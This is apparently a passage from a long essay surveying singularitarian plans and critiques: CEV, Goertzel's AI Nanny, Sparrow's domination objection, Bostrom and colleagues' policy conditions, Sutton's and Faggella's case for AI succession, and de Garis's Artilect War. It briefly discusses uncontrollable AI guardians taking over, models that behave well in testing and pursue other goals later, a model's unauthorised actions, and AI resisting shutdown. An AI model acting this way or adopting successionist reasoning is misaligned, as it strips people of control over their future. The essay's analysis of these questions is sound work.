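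A Last Judge is hard to choose because one who is easily shocked might reject a good future, while one who tolerates everything might approve a terrible one. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone from 1800 would have been horrified by the year 2000, including some of its moral progress. The judge also can't protect people from a fault that appears after the programmers set the AI irrevocably in motion, which Yudkowsky expected they would eventually have to do.

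CEV also doesn't guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people are kind at heart, and that the other 80% might vote to exclude them or to allow the torture of artificial minds. He refused to write in a bill of rights because he expected at least three of every ten rights he chose to be mistakes, and because he thought programmers who dictated the outcome would be taking over the world. When a libertarian reader objected that CEV could still coerce individuals, Yudkowsky conceded that he was wrong to allow this if libertarianism is correct. He preferred a collective procedure because it could later grant everyone independence, whereas fully independent individuals could never vote to change their arrangement.

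### A fair procedure as a way to avoid war

Yudkowsky also wanted to give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing one and feared making a mistake. Neither side was likely to persuade the other to adopt its values, but both might agree that whoever built the AI should consult all of humanity.

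Suppose four projects have equal chances of winning. Each values a future under its own rules at 100, under a rival's at 0, and under CEV at 60. Without an agreement, each can expect 25, so all of them should prefer CEV. But a project that believes it has a 70% chance of winning expects 70, so it has a reason to refuse. CEV is therefore most attractive before anyone has a clear lead.

Other people would also have to believe the promise. In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky complained that it was unfair to describe CEV as declaring war on the rest of humanity, because its programmers wouldn't impose their own values. Hanson commented that the programmers would still be choosing the procedure, even if it was fair, and that many people would see an AI built to take over the world as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replied that dividing a pie into equal shares isn't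 like taking all of it.

The comparison is fair as a judgement of motives, but people at the table can see the pie, and outsiders couldn't check what a secret AI project was really building. Hanson added that if the AI took two years to become superintelligent and outsiders noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could stay secret that long, which means the peace would depend on hiding the AI from the people it was meant to serve.

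### Joy, growth and choice

In February 2004 Ben Goertzel proposed a different set of goals in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004). He used "transcension" for any fundamental change in the nature of mind that technology brings about, whether quickly or slowly. He wanted the AI to follow a principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, which he summed up as "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

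The first of his three aims was happiness. An AI that pursued only happiness might turn the universe into one endless wave of pleasure with nobody left to think, so he added growth, meaning more patterns of greater complexity. An AI that pursued only happiness and growth might still replace human beings with something happier and more complex, so he added respect for people's choices.

But choice is only one of the three aims. The AI maximises *a*H + *b*G + *c*C, where H, G and C stand for happiness, growth and choice, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each matters. It will override someone's choice whenever doing so raises *a*H + *b*G by more than it lowers *c*C. For any fixed weights, a large enough gain meets this condition, and a superintelligence might be able to produce very large gains. If it could house a billion joyful minds in the matter that a town uses, it might take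 that matter even if the townspeople wanted to stay.

Goertzel saw the problem and described a variant that puts choice first and considers happiness and growth only when people's choices conflict. He still preferred the original, partly because people under the variant might choose to play video games alone forever. That seems a weak reason to give up the protection, since a person who plays games all day doesn't endanger anybody.

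Goertzel's main objection to Yudkowsky's approach was technical. He thought that a big, messy collection of human values was unlikely to survive while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and that a short, abstract principle had a better chance. He called this an intuition that researchers should test on simpler AIs. Even if he is right, a principle that lasts isn't necessarily a good one, and he himself thought that a lust for power would survive for the same reason.

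He also doubted that anyone could promise people the chance to go on living as they do now. Developers could lie about this, persuade people to accept the risk, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion, and hoped a broad group of people would choose the AI's principles. He mentioned that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard wanted a democratic decision, but wasn't sure himself that this was the best method.

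### An AI nanny for 200 years

Goertzel contrasted this "AI Buddha" with an "AI Big Brother" that would keep the world stable and stop people from building anything too dangerous. In 2004 he disliked the Big Brother idea, which might involve altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers. By 2011 he had reluctantly come to accept a gentler version.

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, argued that people can't stop technology from advancing, and that these advances let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He thought nobody knew how to build a Friendly superintelligence, but that a more limited machine, an "AI nanny", could protect humanity while people worked on the problem. The nanny would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and prevent anyone from developing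 technologies that threatened its work. It would not rewrite its goals or rapidly increase its own intelligence, and it would hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel described the nanny as mildly superhuman, by which he meant as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. People would have almost no chance of removing it if it resisted.

The nanny would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If a strong majority means two thirds, the nanny could still do something that five billion of today's 8.3 billion people opposed. The nanny itself would also predict what people would oppose. Goertzel wanted it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood its goals, but admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

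His paper of the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would prevent the singularity forever, although in 2011 he had called a permanent limit on new technology undesirable. People might consent to a guardian for a few generations but refuse a permanent one, and only the nanny itself could enforce a time limit on its role.

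### How much coercion each plan needs

| Plan | What the guardian prevents | What people can refuse | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Harming others, or creating minds to harm | Uploading, but not the Sysop | No fixed date |
| CEV | Whatever extrapolated humanity rules out | Nothing for certain once it runs | When its output replaces it |
| Voluntary Joyous Growth | No fixed list | Anything, unless the gains from overriding them are large enough | No fixed date |
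| AI Nanny | Dangerous technologies, including rival AIs | Actions that a strong majority would oppose | Within 200 years |

The AI Nanny is the most openly coercive of these plans. It breaks the rule of Nonsuppression completely, because its main purpose is to stop research by force. Goertzel compared it to government, which he also disliked but considered necessary. He thought someone would have to install it either through much closer cooperation between powerful states or "without asking everybody else's permission". The second would be a conquest, even if nobody died. Özkural thought communities would never give up their independence to an AI under United Nations control.

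The Sysop would coerce fewer people in daily life, since most people never want to torture anyone. Nobody can know CEV's output beforehand, so it might be gentler still or much harsher. People who consent to CEV must therefore trust a method without knowing its result, as a defendant trusts a jury. The amount of coercion under Voluntary Joyous Growth depends on three weights that Goertzel never specified.

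### A kind master is still a master

Drawing on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, the philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2023 that even a perfectly friendly guardian would make people unfree. As *Digital Domination* (2025) explains, Pettit thinks that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. To be free, people also need what Pettit calls "antipower", some power of their own over those who govern them.

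*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates this with a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. Sparrow says the same of people under a superintelligence. A government is compatible with freedom only if its citizens can ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow the guardian. Even if the guardian were kind, people would be in the position of well-treated pets.

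Some people wouldn't mind being dominated by a friendly AI. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that we want to be the family pet. Luck himself replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, as many philosophers conceive of him, would have even more power over people than a superintelligence, and people could do even less about it. If domination is enough to make a friendly AI undesirable, then everyone should also hope that God doesn't exist, and anyone who hopes that he does must reject some part of the argument.

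This reply is effective against believers, but an atheist can accept the conclusion. The two cases also differ because philosophers can define God as perfectly good, while programmers have to make a machine good and may fail. The risk of a defective machine makes it much more worrying that nobody could remove its power.

Another reply is that a guardian with the right design couldn't want to harm people, so it wouldn't be able to interfere at will. Sparrow doubts that a machine with such fixed limits would count as an intelligent agent. Luck answers that most of us couldn't bring ourselves to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. He seems right, but fixed goals create a different danger, because nobody can correct a mistake in them.

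Yudkowsky's defence was that a good guardian would barely be noticeable. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagined it improving the way the world works, then being no more intrusive than a law of physics and disappearing once people could do without it. People don't usually feel dominated by gravity, but a guardian, unlike gravity, would have opinions about them and could decide to change. His better argument is that people may not have the option of living without a master. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a kind one is preferable to a cruel or indifferent one. In that case, Sparrow's objection is more a reason to stop everyone from building a superintelligence, if that is possible, than a reason to prefer another design.

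Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion about government by superintelligence. Rost notes that people already accept decisions from central banks and courts that know more than they do, but can judge these institutions by their results, question them and change their powers. These checks depend on people understanding roughly what the institutions are doing. Without that understanding, Rost argues, the checks start to fail together.

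For example, if auditors, courts and legislators each miss an abuse 20% of the time, and they work independently, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the guardian's own explanations, one successful deception fools all three, and they may all miss the abuse close to 20% of the time. Rost thinks better institutions could limit a superintelligence's remit and prepare for its failure. But he thinks political theory doesn't yet have an answer to domination by a permanently more capable governor.

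### Nobody can yet guarantee the goals

All these plans need a guardian that has the intended goals. Yudkowsky said that choosing something nice for the AI to do was the easiest part of the problem to explain, but far from the hardest part. An AI that learned to make people smile might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. One that pursued a reward signal might fill it with machinery for recording rewards. Either AI would kill everyone by doing what its training had rewarded.

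The goals must also survive the AI's changes to itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications. If each one had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the goals, the goals would have about a 37% chance of surviving them all. For a 99% chance, the risk per modification would have to be about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing can't show that a risk is that small, so he wanted something closer to a mathematical proof.

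Goertzel's nanny avoids part of this problem because it doesn't rewrite itself freely. But according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. In 2011 Goertzel had rejected the stronger claim that a nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI that rewrites itself. He is probably right that the nanny is easier to build, but it still needs to understand what counts as a dangerous technology or a strong majority. Its surveillance and robots would make a misunderstanding disastrous.

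Goertzel's confidence also depended on the kind of AI people would build. He expected a system with explicitly written goals, and admitted that it would be harder to make a nanny from a brain-like system that its designers barely understood. Today's leading models are much closer to the second kind, because their developers train them on examples and rewards and can't just read their goals from a file.

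Özkural considered the danger far-fetched. He argued that more intelligence should help a machine understand ethics, and that developers could avoid most of the risk by building AIs that answer questions and don't act on their own. The second suggestion was sensible, but companies now sell agents that work alone for hours or days. Understanding ethics also doesn't guarantee caring about it, since people who understand it can still commit fraud.

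Researchers have made progress, though not enough for a guardian. Rost reports that they can now identify individual features inside commercial models but can't yet explain whole decisions. Weaker overseers can partly supervise stronger models. But a sufficiently capable AI can exploit any reward that only approximates what people want, and a model might behave well during testing and pursue other goals afterwards. Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026, after one of its models took unauthorised actions, shows that leading developers still have trouble with systems much weaker than a Sysop. Yudkowsky has lost confidence that anyone can carry out his plan in time.

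Rost also calls it an open question whether developers can make an AI accept correction or shutdown when it is capable enough to resist. This property, called corrigibility, would make a guardian much safer to try, because people could switch it off if its goals were wrong. It would also answer part of Sparrow's objection, since people would again have some power over their governor. But whoever controlled the switch could threaten to use it unless the guardian favoured them, so people would have to share that control before they turned the guardian on.

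## Who must benefit and who must consent

Before people can share control of a guardian, they have to decide who gets a share. The same problem comes up if machines trade with people or merge with them, because any of these transitions could endanger people who had no part in it. Most writers on the subject think everyone should benefit, but fewer think everyone must consent first, and some would be content with a future without people.

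### Conditions for any route

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for conditions that people with very different politics could accept. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those are, instead of defending one theory of justice. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting point. For example, someone who cares a little about economic equality and someone who cares a lot might both have reason to care more if machines replaced nearly all human labour.

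Their conditions fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Efficiency covers the total gain. Progress should be fast enough for people now alive to enjoy it, safety methods should be cheap enough that developers use them, and institutions should keep order during the transition. Another condition, conditional stabilization, allows for a good deal of coercion. It requires that somebody be able to step in, perhaps with worldwide surveillance or a single world authority, if countries or companies would otherwise fail to cooperate and cause a catastrophe.

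Allocation is about who gets the gains. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If a superintelligence might kill everyone, she shares the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefit.

A rough calculation shows how large that benefit would have to be. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of success. A person with 40 years left would lose four years on average, so success must be worth at least 4.4 extra years to that person. A child with 70 years left would need 7.8 extra years, and someone with eight years left would need less than one. Equal shares of the benefit might therefore be too small for the young.

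Such generosity could be very cheap. If the world's output grew 55-fold, paying everyone $40,000 a year would take only 5% of it. That growth is just under six doublings, which would take about two centuries at the past century's pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, or six months at Hanson's pace of one doubling a month.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, whether the powerful give anything at all matters much more than whether they give 1% or 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. Someone still has to make sure the powerful give even that much, and Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions may lose their reason to pay once they no longer need people.

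They apply similar reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If the value of power grows with the square root of the number of lives, the gamble is worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, while the certain option is worth 1. As long as nobody knows who will build the first superintelligence, nearly everyone has a reason to agree that each person should keep some guaranteed power.

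### New minds and new voters

The third heading, population, adds digital minds to those who must benefit. Developers might create minds that can suffer, perhaps by accident during training, and run vast numbers of them. Bostrom and colleagues call the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime" and want to prevent it.

Digital minds would also be hard to fit into a democracy. If each copy had a vote, a mind that doubled its copies every day would outnumber humanity in 33 days. A society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, limit copying, or let people buy elections by paying for more copies. One remedy is to split one vote equally among all copies of a mind, so that eight copies would each get an eighth of a vote. This would protect the existing electorate but disadvantage a copy that came to disagree with the other seven.

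For the decision-making process, Bostrom and colleagues ask for wisdom, technical understanding, adaptable rules and the ability to decide quickly, since treaties usually take years. Speed is hard to combine with consent, because informing billions of people and hearing their answers takes time. As an alternative to deciding quickly, Bostrom and colleagues suggest slowing developments down until ordinary decision-making can keep up.

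They also warn that consent could lose its value. A "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything, so a person's agreement would no longer show that a deal was good for them. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser, though the adviser would have to be loyal.

### Wood's principles and Altman's two steps

David Wood has written a definition of singularitarians and 21 rules for developers. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* lists the rules, which first appeared in his 2021 book *Vital Foresight*. Six concern goals and outcomes, and include asking whether a product is desirable and allowing for rare but extreme results. Another six describe good technical solutions, five cover responsible development, and four deal with how the rules should evolve and who enforces them.

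Some of the rules are much stricter than they sound. Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics* explains that "Reject opacity" means being wary of systems whose workings nobody understands, which include today's leading models. Two other rules are to halt development if developers don't uphold the principles and to turn the principles into law. Wood therefore accepts what the Singularitarian rule of Nonsuppression forbade.

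Transpolitica's *Responsible development* also calls for holding developers accountable, and criticises software licences in which they accept no responsibility for errors. Accountability works well for ordinary damage but badly for extinction, because no court would be left to hear the case. Inspection beforehand therefore has to replace the threat of a lawsuit.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggests two steps in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Developers should first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably works towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misaligned AI is the social media feed, which serves people's short-term wish to keep scrolling at the expense of what they want from their lives. Developers should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.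 Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks growing wealth will allow a new social contract to emerge gradually.

The order of the steps is sensible, but companies haven't kept to it. They already sell increasingly capable agents to more than a billion people while the first step remains unfinished. Fortune (2026) reported in July 2026 that Altman was looking beyond superintelligence to "what is the next thing". The essay doesn't explain how anyone would find out what people collectively want. Wide access doesn't give people control, since a customer with a cheap subscription can use a model but has no say in what the company trains next.

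| | Bostrom and colleagues | Wood | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Control methods cheap enough for developers to use | Systems that outsiders can inspect, and a halt if developers break the rules | Solve alignment first |
| **Benefits** | A share for everyone exposed to the risk, and decent treatment of digital minds | A clear account of risks to users and outsiders | Cheap, widely available superintelligence |
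| **Decisions** | Wise, fast and adaptable institutions | Many perspectives, then consensus and law | Freedom for users within bounds that society sets |

None of the three requires the public's agreement before development starts. Wood comes closest, because he wants consensus on the principles and a halt if developers ignore them. Altman asks the world to discuss the limits on how people use superintelligence, but assumes that companies will build it.

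### A singularity that kills everyone

All three lists assume that people should survive to enjoy the benefits. In the Principles of 2000, Yudkowsky considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which people somehow knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, including Singularitarians. He wrote that creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

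He called this possibility significantly less attractive than his hope of endless growth for everyone, and added that the best available action may still be a bad one. He raised it partly because he thought futurists who had openly faced such a possibility would be less afraid of it. He has since disowned his writing from this period.

But the comparison with old age is misleading. People who die of old age have usually lived long lives, and they leave others behind. A Shiva-Singularity would kill children along with their grandparents and leave no later generations. Even if someone were bound to build the fatal machine eventually, delaying it by a century would let almost everyone alive today finish their lives first. Globalism would not protect people from this outcome, since the Singularitarians would die too.

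The fact that humanity could share a goal also doesn't show that it does. Yudkowsky supposed that if superintelligences were right to break people up for spare atoms, people with enhanced minds would understand why and agree to die. This reasoning replaces the consent of actual people with the imagined consent of people who think differently, and it could justify almost anything.

### Sutton's argument for succession

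On the successor view, handing the future to machine minds can be good even if humanity does not continue. Its most eminent advocate is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on machines that learn by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
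- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the same four claims from a talk he gave that September.

Patel accepted all four of Sutton's claims, but at least two are open to doubt. Countries without a common government have phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although it helped that companies could make cheap substitutes. The cleverest people don't usually end up with the most power, because armies, money and votes matter too. Sutton's fourth claim is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is as large as the one between people and apes.

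Even an inevitable change might be bad, so Sutton also argues that people should welcome this one. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and improve their own design. He thinks people should take pride in starting the fourth stage and can choose to regard the machines as their offspring. In *The future of AI*, he also calls for "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and opposes centralised control based on fear.

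Patel answered that kinship isn't enough. Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted to teach AIs honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents teach their children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. He also pointed out that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. He is right, but that is a better reason to give people more influence than to take away what they have.

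The comparison with children also comes up in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, where Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents surely wouldn't, but societies do have ways to stop grown children who become violent. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. That may well be true if they have feelings. But people could treat them decently without giving them control of the future, much as a country can owe foreigners decent treatment without letting them choose its government.

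Towards the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument. If succession will happen whatever people want, it will be imposed on those who don't want it.

### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. He interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode of his podcast series on the idea. In his own essays, Faggella asks above all that a successor be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He calls what is worth preserving "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, interprets this as something like the spark of life, which people have a duty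 to pass on to a superior species before they step aside.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives more concrete criteria: AIs would be more acceptable as successors if they were conscious, were clearly separate individuals rather than one hive mind, and cared about art, science and philosophy. Curiosity alone wouldn't be enough, because even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to build better paperclip factories.

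Consciousness is the most important of these criteria, but it is hard to check. Researchers have no agreed test for it, and a machine trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. If people stepped aside when they were 90% sure that their successors were conscious, they would be accepting a 10% chance of a future in which nobody experienced anything. "Potentia" is even harder to measure, so two people could agree that a successor must have it but disagree about whether any particular candidate does.

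A second Edge essay, separate from the one on machine-run companies, presents a milder version of the view. Its author thinks *Homo sapiens* will almost certainly be a historical footnote in a thousand years, and that this may be acceptable depending on how the transition goes. Machines could wipe people out, as people presumably did the Neanderthals, but the author expects them to draw on what humans can contribute instead. Human contributions would gradually fade, and by then people "may not actually care". It would be difficult to tell from the outside whether they were content or had been swayed by a super-persuader.

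### Replies to the successor view

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, where Faggella brought his supporters together. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Vox called for a new humanism in response.

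Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* finds a contradiction in the view that humanity is an expendable stepping stone, because supporters of this view also assume that intelligent, conscious beings have an important place in the universe. If consciousness matters, then so do the eight billion people who already have it. A supporter could reply that people matter but better minds would matter more. This reply is consistent, but it would equally justify replacing those minds with still better ones.

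Shapiro used to believe in succession. He still finds the arguments for it compelling, since nothing in physics requires humans to stay superior to machines, but he now disagrees with the conclusion. These views are consistent because a machine can surpass people at everything without gaining a right to their planet.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres thinks critics of AI succession have focused too narrowly. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by separate machines but still want the human species to be replaced by posthumans, whom they expect to be transformed versions of themselves. Torres counts both these people and those who favour succession by separate machines as favouring extinction. The charge is hasty if a person can survive as an upload and nobody has to become one, but it is serious if either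 condition fails.

The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* similarly asks who would own the computers that run uploaded minds and predicts that the rich would keep everyone else out.

Public statements on the subject can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", meaning a species that starts up its successor. He did not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took the post as support for replacing humans, and that Gary Marcus called it terrifying.

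Others accept the loss of human control without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a leading AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule over everyone. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was much better than everybody dying. Teslo found such resignation common in San Francisco. It differs from Sutton's pride, but it could lead to the same future if the people who build the machines no longer think they have a choice.

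### The charge of contempt for democracy

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised the problem of consent early in the movement's history. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute for trusting brilliant researchers over elected governments. He argued that researchers would not decide what the most dangerous AIs valued, because those AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion rather than $5,000, owned by corporations and governments that wanted profit or power. These owners would buy the researchers' breakthroughs, hire the researchers or seize their work. He thought only a strong public movement could push governments to make AI serve everyone.

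Second, he complained that the guidelines didn't define important words. Under them, for example, the AI was to correct its goals if these were "mistaken", but programmers or the AI itself would decide what counted as a mistake. A wealthy owner could therefore choose whatever definition suited it.

The critique set off a long discussion on the institute's mailing list. One defender argued that the guidelines were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other values, so somebody must choose the first ones. Goertzel suggested that the two sides mainly disagreed about how fast the singularity would develop. The speed matters because a regulator can inspect a project that takes ten years but not one that goes from harmless to superhuman over a weekend. The institute asked Hibbard to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and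 he did.

The debate convinced Hibbard that the institute despised the democratic process because it despised the general public. He cited messages from Yudkowsky and another list member, Samantha Atkins, and compared the debate to his arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that movements which claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery once they gain power.

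The charge has some basis, since Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 had treated public attention as a danger. But a person can doubt that Congress could write a workable law without despising voters, and a comparison with Marxism can't prove Hibbard's "always". A year after Hibbard made the charge, Yudkowsky's CEV gave everyone's wishes equal standing, though it relied on predicting those wishes rather than on a vote. Hibbard's best point was about ownership. The most capable AIs do now run in data centres that cost billions, and companies decide what to train them for.

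### The TESCREAL critique

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have made a much broader accusation against a group of ideologies that they named TESCREAL in 2023: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism looks forward to humanity expanding into space and merging with technology, while longtermism gives great weight to people in the far future. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that these ideologies overlap, share founders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that believers use the threat of extinction, or the promise of utopia, to justify dangerous projects and to distract from the harm AI already does, especially to minorities.

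Critics object that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. In *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan wrote that the groups aren't a monolithic movement and that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he was apparently great friends with cosmists, though he had never met one. Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes called the concept a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups incompatible philosophies together. The philosopher Seth Lazar finds it highly polemical and says it leaves out much of the history of AI. Torres answered that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

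Gebru and Torres are right about some of the history. The Singularitarians came from the Extropians, and many of the same people wrote for both movements. But a shared origin doesn't show that people want the same things now. Yudkowsky wants a law to stop superintelligence, while effective accelerationists want fewer limits on AI. Eugenics in a movement's past also doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

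The critique is more persuasive about who makes the decisions. A small, wealthy and unrepresentative group is choosing a future for everyone, which would be a problem even if the group had no connection with eugenics.

### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most people in Britain and the United States don't want companies to develop superhuman AI as things stand. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should wait until they had proved it safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

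The American figure of 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions, so it doesn't measure opposition to superintelligence itself. Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on the issue, asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The question wasn't about superintelligence, but the answers make it less likely that the campaigners' wording explains the whole result.

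For samples of about 2,000, random error is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger limitation is that many respondents may never have thought about superintelligence before the interviewer asked. The surveys also covered only the United States and Britain, which have about 5% of the world's population, so they left out people elsewhere, such as the girl in Azerbaijan.

In October 2025 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The statement makes consent a requirement separate from safety, unlike the lists by Bostrom, Wood and Altman.

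### Opting out when everyone shares the risk

Defenders of a peaceful singularity often promise that nobody will have to take part. People could decline an implant, stay biological or live without machines. These freedoms are valuable, but someone who refused a superintelligence's products would still be exposed to the risk of building one.

Someone who refuses to join a drug trial avoids the drug's side effects, but someone who refuses to use a superintelligence is still exposed to the risk of building it. If the machine has a 10% chance of killing everyone, people who never use it face the same 10% risk as those who do. Letting people opt out is therefore no substitute for getting their consent to the launch, though it can protect them from an unwanted way of life afterwards if humanity survives.

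Getting every individual's consent would be practically impossible, however, and a single refusal could stop the project for everyone else. Even if each of 8.3 billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, about eight would refuse on average, and the chance that nobody did would be roughly one in 4,000.

People who must share a risk usually decide on it collectively. If 60% of the world voted to go ahead, however, the launch would expose 3.3 billion people to a danger they had voted against. People accept losing ordinary votes partly because they can try again at the next election. They could not vote again after a launch that killed them or put an uncontrollable machine in charge. This is a good reason to require much more than a bare majority for a launch, and less for a delay that voters can later end. A delay is also irreversible for those who die during it, so their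 votes should count as much as anyone's.

Altman once seemed to accept that outsiders deserve a say. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, but no such election has taken place. In a remark that Torres quotes, Altman explained that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

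## Whether force can be kept out

People who have no say in the launch of a superintelligence that could kill them may try to stop it by force. The transition to a machine-dominated society could therefore turn violent even if the machines never harmed anyone. Governments might also use force to control who builds superintelligence.

### De Garis's war over godlike machines

In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, which he later condensed into a paper of the same name, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted a world war over whether to build superintelligence. He did not oppose the technology, and in 2008 he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural network modules. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he says people will become alarmed before the machines get really smart, so he expects them to fight one another and rejects the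 "Terminator" scenario of humans fighting machines.

De Garis calls a godlike machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ bit operations per second, and thinks a handheld computer that stored one bit on each atom could perform 10⁴⁰. One the size of an asteroid could perform 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times as many as a brain. He expected engineers to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but they are nowhere near it. But the war he predicts requires only that machines get visibly smarter every year, until people have to decide whether to let them overtake humanity.

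De Garis expects three camps to form. Cosmists want to build artilects, partly because human concerns seem tiny to them beside the universe and partly because building gods satisfies a religious impulse. Terrans want to stop them, because artilects might come to see people as pests and would be too complex to predict. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. Some Cyborgs hope, as Kurzweil's readers might, that merging will prevent the conflict. De Garis thinks it will make the conflict more likely, because Terrans will see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect and will grow more alarmed as the number of cyborgs rises.

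The conflict then escalates in five steps:

1. Robots and artificial brains become a huge industry, and the debate spreads from specialists to the public.
2. Political parties form around the camps.
3. Extremists assassinate company heads and burn down robot factories.
4. The Terrans decide to strike while they can still win. They seize the world government that de Garis expects by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
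5. The Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, strike back.

The fourth step rests on a moral calculation. De Garis writes that Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than lose billions of human beings. If killing five million people were certain to stop the artilects, it would on average save more lives than it took whenever the artilects had more than a 0.06% chance of exterminating all 8.3 billion humans. But de Garis expects the Cosmists to fight back. If the attack has a 50% chance of starting a war that kills four billion, the threshold rises to about 24%. If the attack also has only a 50% chance of stopping the artilects, the threshold is 48%.

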